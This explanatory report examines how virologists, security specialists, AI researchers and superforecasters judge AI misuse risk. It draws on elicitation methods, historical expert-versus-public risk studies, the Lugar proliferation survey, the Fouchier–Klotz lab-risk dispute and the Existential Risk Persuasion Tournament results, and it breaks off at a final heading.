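# How domain expertise shifts judgments of AI misuse risk

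## What is AI misuse risk, and who counts as an insider when it is judged?

AI misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who deliberately use an AI system to do damage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. It separates misuse from two other types of AI risk: malfunctions, where the system fails or behaves unexpectedly, and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society and the economy. Some harm from misuse is already happening. Criminals clone voices to trick people into sending money, and attackers use AI tools when they break into computer networks. Other harms are feared but have not happened so far, above all an epidemic that someone starts with an AI system's help.

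Somebody has to estimate both. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. When tests are inconclusive, the estimate depends on judgment, and the obvious people to ask are domain experts, who have training or work experience in the field where the harm would occur, such as virologists for viruses and hackers for hacking. They often judge the danger differently from everyone else. It is hard to say whether they judge it better, partly because a single act of misuse involves several fields, and an insider in one of them (someone who works in it) is usually an outsider in the rest.

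### The chain from intent to harm

For misuse to do damage, somebody has to try, the attempt has to work technically, nobody must stop it, and some amount of harm has to follow. Analysts who put numbers on misuse mostly multiply along a chain of this kind. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Splitting the chance of success in two, so that "it works" stands apart from "nobody stops it", gives:

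*expected harm per year = people who try × attempts per person × chance that an attempt works × chance that nobody stops it × harm per success*

In one kind of phone scam, the caller uses a clone of a grandchild's voice to beg for money. A fraud investigator is best placed to judge how many people would try this, but whether the clone convinces anyone is a question about speech and hearing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time. The study used recordings, however, and did not measure how well grandparents could protect themselves by hanging up and ringing the grandchild back.

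Stopping stolen money takes yet another kind of expertise. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), has a Recovery Asset Team that works to freeze stolen transfers, and its staff know things about banks that speech scientists don't. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that in 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. Voice-clone "distress" scams made up a little over $5 million of those losses. The FBI thinks these figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and many victims probably never realise that AI played a part.

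This division of knowledge matters because a precise estimate of one link does little to improve the total if another link is wrong by a factor of ten. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 scammers make 200 calls each per year, 5% of the calls persuade someone, half of the transfers go through, and the average loss is $2,000. Losses then total $10 million a year. A speech scientist who corrects the 5% to 6% raises that estimate to $12 million, while an investigator who discovers that there are 10,000 scammers raises it to $100 million.

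The same holds for more serious cases, though there is far less data on them. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled one narrow scenario where one to five people start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He multiplied six factors and rated how much public evidence exists for each. The table compares his factors with the four links and lists the occupations closest to each one.

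| Link | Factor in Righetti's model | Public evidence | Nearest occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people try? | Number of people with the education and money to attempt it | High | Education and labour statisticians |
| Do people try? | Share of them who would pursue such an attack | Low | Terrorism researchers, intelligence analysts |
| Does it work? | Success under good laboratory conditions | Low | Virologists |
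| Does anyone stop them? | Success in the real world, despite police and other obstacles | Medium | Police, security specialists |
| How much harm? | Chance that a release grows into an epidemic | Low | Virologists, epidemiologists |
| How much harm? | Deaths if it does | High | Epidemiologists |

A virologist has expertise in two of the six rows, and the evidence for both is thin. The factors also interact. In Righetti's model, raising only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10%, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share of those graduates who would attempt an attack, to one in a million, leaves expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Making both changes raises the figure above 100,000. Someone who understands only the laboratory work can therefore be right about how much an AI system helps with it without knowing how much that help changes expected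 deaths.

The chance of success at one step in an attack can depend on success at earlier steps, so an analyst can't simply collect one number per step from separate specialists and multiply them. Reviewers of Righetti's draft pointed out that people who manage the difficult laboratory work are probably unusually able or determined, and so more likely than the average attacker to evade the police. The estimated chance of escaping detection therefore has to be for people who have already completed the laboratory work.

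### Four kinds of judge

Practitioners do the work that an attacker would have to do. In biology they are virologists, and in computer security they are penetration testers, whom organisations authorise to attack their systems to find weak points before criminals do. Practitioners know how often this work goes wrong and where beginners tend to get stuck, but their job doesn't teach them how many people want to cause an epidemic.

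Security specialists are best placed to answer that question because they study who attackers are, what they want, how they plan and how they get caught. Much of this knowledge comes from case files. To estimate how often lone attackers would fail outside the laboratory, Righetti drew on research in which 26% of lone attackers had divulged specific intentions beforehand, and on another study in which 76% had leaked something. Such findings are directly relevant to whether anyone stops an attack, but a virologist would have no professional reason to know them.

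AI researchers are insiders on AI itself because they know what the systems can do, how quickly they are improving and how well safeguards hold up. But they may know no more about viruses, banks and terrorists than any other well-read person.

Generalist forecasters claim no expertise in any of these fields. The best known are the superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts in past tournaments. They are skilled at finding comparable cases, weighing fragmentary evidence and stating probabilities carefully. Righetti looked for comparable cases too when he had to guess how long a would-be attacker would persist. Besides terrorist case studies, he used research on dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. He admits that such comparisons may not carry over, and he used them only as a check, but a specialist might never have thought to look at them.

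Real people can fit more than one of these types, and the word "expert" in a survey can hide which type answered. Righetti had six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters review his model. The six experts included a scholar of emergency management who directs a programme on unconventional weapons, a statistician at the research institute RAND, a biochemist who owns a homeland-security consultancy and a molecular biologist who builds AI systems for science. His short biographies mention nobody who currently works in a virology laboratory. The panel is sensible for the question he asked, but its answers come mostly from people who study the threat, and it would be a mistake to read them as virologists' views.

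People who know a field deeply and also understand AI well are even scarcer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought meaningful estimates require people with both kinds of knowledge. They also noted that good generalist forecasters can compete with domain specialists on some estimation tasks, but left open whether this holds for questions as technical as how much a language model helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

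### How opinions become numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or other estimates from experts. It is structured because people make predictable errors when they guess freely. They rely on whatever comes easily to mind, stay too close to the first number they thought of, and sound too confident. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a methodological guide, recommends asking for written reasons, which makes such habits easier to spot.

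One common form is the Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Murray and colleagues ran a modified version for one of their cyberattack models. Nine security experts gave estimates, discussed the points of contention with a facilitator, and estimated again. They differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than over probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a count of attackers has no such limit. But it also means that the widest disagreements can be about the two ends of the chain, which are well outside the technical skill that made these people experts.

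Reports of such exercises usually give the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people put a risk at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.2%, while the average is above 4% because of one person. The median is less affected by extreme answers, but it also hides how much people disagree. In Righetti's survey, the medians of experts and superforecasters were close, yet some individuals gave 90% ranges that did not overlap.

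Many estimates start from a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past, but it is hard to choose which kind of event to count. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by violent groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Among lone individuals who sought biological agents, 10 out of 48 (21%) succeeded. The narrower class is closer to the case being judged, but it contains only 48 cases. Righetti also suspects that successes are more likely than failures to be recorded.

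The past is also a limited guide to AI risk, so forecasters use conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some stated event has happened. Righetti estimates that, before any new AI capability, an epidemic of the kind he models has a 0.15% chance of happening each year. If an AI system passes two defined tests, one for laboratory help and one for planning help, his estimate is 1.0%. A forecaster can give the second estimate without believing that any AI system will pass the tests soon.

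Such a test looks for uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from access to an AI system, compared with other tools. The comparison is essential because an AI system that repeats what a search engine would have found provides no uplift. Developers tie their safeguards to hazard thresholds, which are levels of capability or estimated risk at which they commit to stronger protection or to holding a model back. Someone has to judge when uplift has become meaningful, and Jackson and colleagues object that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" is too vague to enforce consistently. They also object that most existing thresholds are qualitative or describe only capabilities.

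Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 75% chance, about three in four of them happen. In a survey early in the pandemic, reported in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave ranges that they expected to contain the true figure 75% of the time, but fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside them. Laypeople did worse, including the most numerate quarter of them. Overconfidence is a separate error from optimism or pessimism. The experts' ranges were too narrow and mostly too low, whereas expert predictions in the 2014 Ebola outbreak had been too high.

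### What "a higher risk" can mean

The claim that virologists rate a risk higher than forecasters do can mean at least three things. The virologists may think the event is more probable, they may expect it to do more damage if it happens, or they may simply be more worried, which a survey might measure by asking how concerned they are on a scale from one to five. One person might see a 1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and another a 0.1% chance of an attack that kills 100,000. The first gives a higher probability, but the second person's expected death toll is ten times as large (100 against 10), and either of them might answer "very concerned".

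This problem appears in Righetti's results. With AI help in the laboratory and in planning, the six experts' median probability of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, while their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. When the AI system could also help to identify dangerous viruses, the probability rose to 0.8% and expected deaths to 68,000. Righetti's own figures for expected deaths were 2,000 at baseline and 14,000 with laboratory and planning help, so the experts' median was higher than his at baseline but rose less with that help. The same set of answers could easily support opposite headlines. None of these gaps should carry much weight, because there were only six respondents and the ranges run from dozens of deaths to hundreds of thousands.

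To compare insiders and outsiders fairly, researchers have to ask both groups about the same event, over the same period, under the same assumed condition and in the same unit of measurement. A survey can then show whether their answers differ. Judging whose answers are closer to the truth also requires an outcome, and the AI-assisted catastrophes that worry people most have not happened, so nobody can score forecasts of them. Researchers can score forecasts of smaller and nearer events, including the results of experiments. When several groups predicted the result of a laboratory trial of AI help for novices, the virologists' predictions were the least accurate.

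## Did insiders and outsiders disagree about older hazards?

Long before language models existed, researchers compared how experts and lay people judged the dangers of nuclear power, pesticides, surgery and motorcycles, and later of nanotechnology and the millennium bug. The two groups' answers often differed clearly, and the experts were usually less worried, though not about everything. In most of these studies, the researchers didn't check whose answers were closer to the truth.

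### Thirty hazards and fifteen experts

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein ran the best-known comparison in the late 1970s. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked four groups to order 30 activities and technologies from least to most risky and then rate each one numerically. The least risky item got a 10, so a rating of 200 meant that something was 20 times as risky. Three groups were lay people: members of the League of Women Voters, university students, and members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people who do community service. The fourth group consisted of 15 professional experts.

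The lay groups agreed about many hazards. All considered motorcycles and handguns very risky, and vaccinations and home appliances fairly safe. They disagreed about nuclear power, which League members and students ranked as the riskiest and Active Club members ranked eighth. The experts thought nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much less risky than the lay groups did, but they thought surgery, swimming, X-rays and electric power riskier.

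Slovic and his colleagues then compared the ratings with estimates of each hazard's annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30. The experts' ratings followed the death counts closely, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For the lay groups, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62. The researchers concluded that experts used "risk" to mean annual deaths, while lay people also considered other things.

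The researchers had all four groups rate the hazards on nine qualities, such as how voluntary, familiar, controllable and dreaded each one was. Lay people's risk ratings rose with dread and with how likely a mishap was to be fatal. For League members and students, those two qualities, together with their own guesses about deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one, predicted the risk ratings almost perfectly. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, even though the experts rated the hazards on those qualities much as everyone else did.

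Hazards that seem unfamiliar also tend to seem involuntary and hard to control, and nuclear power scored at or near the bad end on all the undesirable qualities. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths if the next year turned out to be disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment from the same period, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. Lay people and experts therefore disagreed partly about how large a disaster could be, and partly about how much a possible disaster should count when it hardly changes the average yearly death toll.

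An epidemic started on purpose would probably score badly on most of these scales too. Experts also have no record of annual deaths to judge it by, as they had for motorcycles and surgery.

Experts and the public disagreed about older hazards, but which group saw more risk depended on the hazard. The same experts can therefore look complacent or alarmist, depending on which hazard a researcher asks about. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that most radiation experts see less risk than the public in nuclear power and nuclear waste, and more risk in medical X-rays and in radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas. *Risk Perceptions* (Bostrom, 1997) gives a similar example from the US Environmental Protection Agency. In a 1987 study by the agency, experts put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from about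 the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste and polluted water.

### Scientists who disagreed with other scientists

Comparisons of this kind treat experts as one group, but *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993) compared them by field. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also saw more environmental risk in general, objected strongly to imposing risks on people without their consent, and wanted stricter environmental management.

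It is not obvious which of these scientists were the insiders. Physicists and engineers are likely to know more about whether a waste container will leak, while biologists are likely to know more about how a leak would affect people nearby.

Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government also tended to see greater nuclear risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. A one-time survey cannot show whether the job changed people's opinions or people chose jobs that suited their existing opinions. Either way, a researcher who recruits nuclear experts through federal laboratories will probably find less concern about nuclear risks than one who recruits them from university biology departments.

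Bostrom reports that Barke and Jenkins-Smith also found that women and younger scientists were more cautious than their peers. They supported more conservative models of how radiation causes harm for setting policy than for doing science.

Specialists argued for decades about how the harm from radiation depends on the dose, mainly because the effects of very small doses are so hard to measure. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) describes three models. In the threshold model, doses below a certain level probably do no harm. In the linear model, cancers rise in proportion to the dose, however small it is. In the supralinear model, small doses do more harm than the linear model predicts. Many supporters of nuclear programmes argued that the linear model overstated the danger, while critics argued that it understated it. In 2005 a committee of the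 US National Academy of Sciences decided that the evidence for the linear model, which lay between the two sides' positions, had become stronger, although some uncertainty remained.

### Is expertise the reason for the gap?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had by then compared experts with lay people. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. Most of the nine studies had reported large differences, but Rowe and Wright objected that the early studies had weak methods and that in the later ones the two groups differed in more than their expertise.

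Differences in age, gender and education could explain some of the disagreement between specialists and the public. In earlier research that Barke and colleagues summarise, women, younger people, non-white people and people with less education tended to see greater risks, and some of these patterns held among trained scientists too. If a researcher compares mostly male specialists with doctorates to a cross-section of the public, the specialists will probably give lower risk ratings even if their training taught them nothing about the hazard.

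The evidence on accuracy was even thinner. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, point out that the common belief in experts' greater accuracy rested on a single study, in which Slovic and his colleagues surveyed 15 experts. Those 15 people can hardly have been experts in hazards as varied as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. The instructions also asked for judgments of "risk" without making clear to lay people that annual deaths would be the standard. If the experts estimated deaths while the lay people judged how bad each hazard was, the comparison with death counts favoured the experts.

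The direction of the gap also varied. In the study by Slovic and his colleagues, the experts gave 26 of the 30 hazards higher ratings than any of the lay groups did. These ratings may be a poor measure of how worried the experts were, because everyone had to give the safest item a 10 and the experts used a much wider range of numbers above it. In most later studies, specialists such as toxicologists, nuclear scientists and computer scientists saw less risk than the public did. In two others, the groups largely agreed. Managers responsible for preventing losses in North Sea oil and gas production saw the hazards there much as lay people did, and undergraduates rated the political riskiness of countries about as professional analysts did.

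A fairer test of accuracy needs experts who all work in the same field, a task that resembles their job, and a question with a known answer. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, tried to provide all three. Their experts were life insurance underwriters, who assess how likely applicants are to die, and their lay people were university students. Both groups estimated, as frequencies, how likely a person is to die from various conditions and how likely a person is to die after getting one of them. The questions avoided the word "risk".

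The underwriters did better on a number of measures, but not by much, even though the task was familiar to them. The chief underwriter said that judging the chance of death from a given condition captured the essence of his daily work. Both groups ranked the causes of death in roughly the right order, overestimated the chances of dying, and underestimated how much deadlier some conditions are than others. The students did no worse than the underwriters on direct estimates. The underwriters had a clearer advantage when they compared conditions in pairs and judged how many times more likely one was to kill than the other.

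In their 2009 chapter, Wright and colleagues suggest that underwriters can seldom learn from their mistakes. Senior staff assess juniors by how closely the juniors' judgments match their own, and a bad decision may come to light only when a customer dies 20 years into a policy. Weather forecasters, who repeatedly make similar forecasts and soon see the results, are very well calibrated. But exposure alone is not enough. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet in one study they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than lay people, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention. An earlier review of expert judgment by two of the same authors found good performance in six studies and poor performance in nine.

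For misuse, this suggests that a specialist's accuracy should depend on the question. Virologists find out quickly whether their experiments have worked, but nobody gets regular feedback on forecasts of deliberate epidemics.

### What security experts expected from terrorists

Most of the hazards in these studies were accidents, illnesses or side effects, but *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) covered deliberate attacks. Richard Lugar, a US senator who had helped create a programme to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in non-proliferation and national security in late 2004 and early 2005. Eighty-five replied, including a former defence secretary and a former CIA director. He asked for the probability of four kinds of attack anywhere in the world. The biological and chemical attacks had to be major terrorist attacks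 with numerous deaths, and the radiological attack had to affect a major portion of a city.

| Type of attack | Within 5 years: median (average) | Within 10 years: median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Biological | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Chemical | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

Lugar suggested that the combined risk of at least one attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He did not simply multiply the separate answers, because the four risks are not independent.

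By 2015 nobody had carried out a nuclear attack, a major biological attack or a dirty-bomb attack on a city. The chemical forecast is harder to score. Insurgents in Iraq had used chlorine in bombs, and Syrian government forces had killed large numbers of people with sarin, but Lugar had asked about major attacks by terrorists.

One decade without an attack is weak evidence against the experts as a group, although it does refute the four respondents who had put the risk of a nuclear attack at 100%. Even if the 70% was right, there was a 30% chance that the decade would pass without an attack. If the four risks were independent, the experts' ten-year medians would imply about a 38% chance of a decade with no nuclear, biological or radiological attack. A writer on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore too harsh in nearly dismissing the forecasts after four years, with the remark that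 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid.

Lugar also asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and the answers to this question are easier to score. The median answers were two within five years and four within ten. At most one country did so by 2015, North Korea, which carried out its first nuclear test in 2006. Most respondents gave a five-year answer of one or two, which was reasonable, but the ten-year answers were too high. Only 8 of the 77 people who replied expected fewer than two new nuclear states within ten years.

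Lugar surveyed only insiders, so none of this shows that they were more pessimistic than outsiders. He also chose people whose opinions he valued, and said that the survey was not a scientific poll of the field. More than a quarter of the respondents named his own programme, or one of its aims, as the world's top priority in non-proliferation.

Public discussion of the survey lost some of these distinctions. Baxter, Booker and Scouras collected later references to it in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). Several news reports gave the risk of a nuclear attack as 29%, the average, while the journal *Arms Control Today* gave the median, 20%. A headline from the Bellona Foundation, an environmental organisation, reported the 70% risk of any attack as a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism. The collection also includes a *Wall Street Journal* column in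 which Carl Bialik argued that arms experts are naturally biased towards overstating risk because doing so makes their expertise more valuable.

### One laboratory, two estimates

Professional interest does not always push risk estimates upwards. In a dispute over influenza research, by far the lowest estimate came from the person closest to the work, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus MC medical centre in Rotterdam. His group studies how influenza viruses spread through the air between ferrets, work that other researchers had argued was too dangerous. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, recounts that Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby had estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory per year of causing a pandemic that would kill at least two million people.

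Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same US accident records, which covered 70,000 person-years of work with dangerous agents and included no viral infections. He then lowered his estimate of the risk to account for each of his laboratory's precautions.

| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Chance of a laboratory infection |
|---|---|
| US accident records | Below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year |
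| Sealed cabinets, training and other measures, assumed to cut the risk tenfold | Below 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination, about 65% effective | Below 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure, about 80% effective | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Ten people with access to the laboratory | Below 1 in 1 million per year for the laboratory |

An infected worker would also have to pass the virus on. Earlier estimates of this chance ranged from 5% to 60%. Fouchier divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers should shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine them, and by 2 because the viruses had adapted to ferrets, which left at most 3 in 100,000. He multiplied this by the chance of an infection and estimated that a worker would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years.

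Each step in the calculation has some justification, but the total depends on all of them, and they are not independent. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both work only if somebody notices the exposure, so a worker who unknowingly inhales the virus could get neither, even though the calculation includes both. Fouchier openly says that the tenfold reduction for cabinets and training is his own assumption.

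Lynn Klotz, a senior science fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, thought the estimate far too low. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (2015), he contrasted Fouchier's one infection in a million years with a rate of about one in 500 years for high-containment laboratories, based on US records. The rates differ by a factor of 2,000, without considering whether the virus would spread. Klotz also showed that even Fouchier's figure could be worrying. Across 30 laboratories over ten years, he calculated a 0.03% chance of an infection that reached the community, and he assumed a 10% chance that such an infection would start a pandemic. If a pandemic killed 140 million people, the expected death toll would be 4,200.

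Fouchier rejected most of these inputs in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015). He wrote that only a little more than a handful of laboratories did this work and that Klotz had given no reason for the 10%. He called the scenario of 140 million deaths apocalyptic. But he accepted that his own estimate might be too low for three reasons: the tenfold reduction needed more analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out and releasing it. The third reason matters most for misuse, because a calculation based on cabinets and quarantine, which are a virologist's speciality, leaves out people who want to cause harm.

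Fouchier was an insider on his own laboratory's precautions, but he also had an interest in the outcome. He declared that he worked on the research in question and received public funding for it. Klotz worked for an organisation that campaigns for arms control. Righetti cites their exchange as an example of experts reaching vastly different conclusions even with similar models. No accident has shown which of them was right, and many more years without one would hardly distinguish a rate of one infection in 500 years from one in a million years. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a review of known incidents, describes the risk from laboratory accidents as clear but small, which does not settle the argument either.

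### AI researchers and the public

Surveys about AI show much the same gap between experts and the public as surveys about nuclear power. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person judged 15 of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts on average rated the scenarios as more likely (25 against the public's 13) but less risky (19 against 35). They also saw more benefit in the scenarios and gave risk less weight in their overall judgment of AI.

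Experts and the public disagreed in both directions, which the averages don't show. Compared with the experts, the public thought AI was much more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control, and saw far more risk in self-driving cars. The experts saw more risk than the public in an AI that "knows everything about me" and in AI that divides society. Radiation shows a similar pattern, with experts less worried than the public about reactors and more worried about radon.

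Rowe and Wright's objection applies here too. About 78% of the experts were men, against 48% of the public, which could account for some of the difference in perceived risk. The experts were also younger, with a median age of 36.5 against 51, which would tend to push their answers the other way. More than half described themselves as "well-informed" or as having basic knowledge, not as experts. Brauner and colleagues also cite two studies with conflicting results. In one, people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, while in the other, people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more.

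The risk scores come from a question about how risky a development would be for the respondent personally, so they do not measure the probability of a catastrophe. An AI professor might reasonably fear a cyberattack on a hospital without expecting to be a patient there. Criminal use of AI, the scenario closest to misuse, was one of the scenarios that experts and the public evaluated similarly. But researchers who build AI systems are usually outsiders on crime, so their agreement with the public does not show how fraud investigators or police officers would have answered.

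## Do specialists expect more catastrophes than generalist forecasters, and have they been more accurate?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and superforecasters answered the same long list of questions about possible disasters. The specialists generally expected more catastrophes, in one case by a factor of 100, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The tournament allowed a better test than earlier comparisons of expert and lay views of older hazards, which seldom had known answers to score against and in which most of the lay participants claimed no skill at prediction.

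### How the tournament worked

The organisers belonged to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. One of them, the economist Ezra Karger, describes the project's origins in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had looked for estimates of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and found mostly scattered estimates from individuals. People often cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had published a table of his own estimates in a book.

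Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants in the tournament (XPT). The organisers found experts through advertisements, university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. One advertisement, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000 for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. It invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally", a broad definition of an expert.

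Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their answers after a discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' predictions and could revise once more. The process resembles a Delphi study with much more debate, and participants wrote over five million words.

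The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do the same for 2100, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and earned more if those predictions were right. They also offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

Despite the prizes, hardly anyone was persuasive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Participants also gave more ordinary reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One recalled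 often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the subject by then, and said the rest of the team were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

### What the two groups predicted

For most of the headline questions, a catastrophe meant that at least 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

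The next table breaks this down by cause. The experts in each row specialize in that risk, so AI experts judge AI and biorisk experts judge pathogens.

| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humans | 10.25% | 4% | 3 |
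| Engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | 3% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Natural pathogen causes a catastrophe | 0.85% | 1% | 0.9 |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes lead to extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The experts and superforecasters agreed about asteroids and similar dangers, and almost agreed about natural pathogens, so the experts were not more worried about everything. Karger thinks the groups agreed because the historical record gives everyone a base rate for such events. Several teams calculated that past epidemics implied a 20% to 24% chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. But the final medians were lower, at 8.14% for biorisk experts and about 3.6% for superforecasters, mainly because people expected modern medicine to help.

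For engineered pathogens, the gap between experts and superforecasters widens with the size of the disaster. The experts' figure is less than three times the superforecasters' for an epidemic that kills 1% of humanity, but 100 times as high for extinction. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, but it suggests that experts expect about one engineered catastrophe in three to end in extinction, while superforecasters expect about one in 80. The two groups therefore disagree less about whether somebody could cause a terrible epidemic than about whether an epidemic could kill nearly everyone.

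The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about the consequences of AI than about technical progress. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of capabilities, and the experts expected one by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

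A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or were transforming the world just as much. Rose Hadshar reports the results in a summary written with the Institute. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before. Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement.

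Individual forecasters also differed enormously, which the medians don't show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, converts the answers into yearly risks. For extinction caused by AI, the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th. That calculation leaves out seven people who answered exactly zero, six of whom were superforecasters. Zero is a strange answer for a skilled forecaster to give about the next 78 years, because it means that no evidence could ever change their mind.

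People may also have had trouble expressing such small probabilities. When the organisers surveyed the public, respondents who gave odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than those who gave percentages. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but even a much smaller effect could explain part of the hundredfold gap on engineered pathogens.

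Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. Hadshar reports that when participants divided an extra $10,000 among different risks, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. By contrast, Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, examined whether faster scientific progress is good for people if it also helps some of them make dangerous viruses, and found that the answer could depend on which group he believed. He used the tournament's results to estimate the yearly risk that new biotechnology would add, and the experts' forecasts implied an extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'.

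In one version of Clancy's model, speeding up science does more harm than good under the experts' forecasts for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, which Clancy leans towards, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the harm to outweigh the good. If he ignores extinction and counts only the additional deaths from smaller disasters, the benefits of science outweigh the harms under either group's forecasts.

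### Which forecasts are about misuse?

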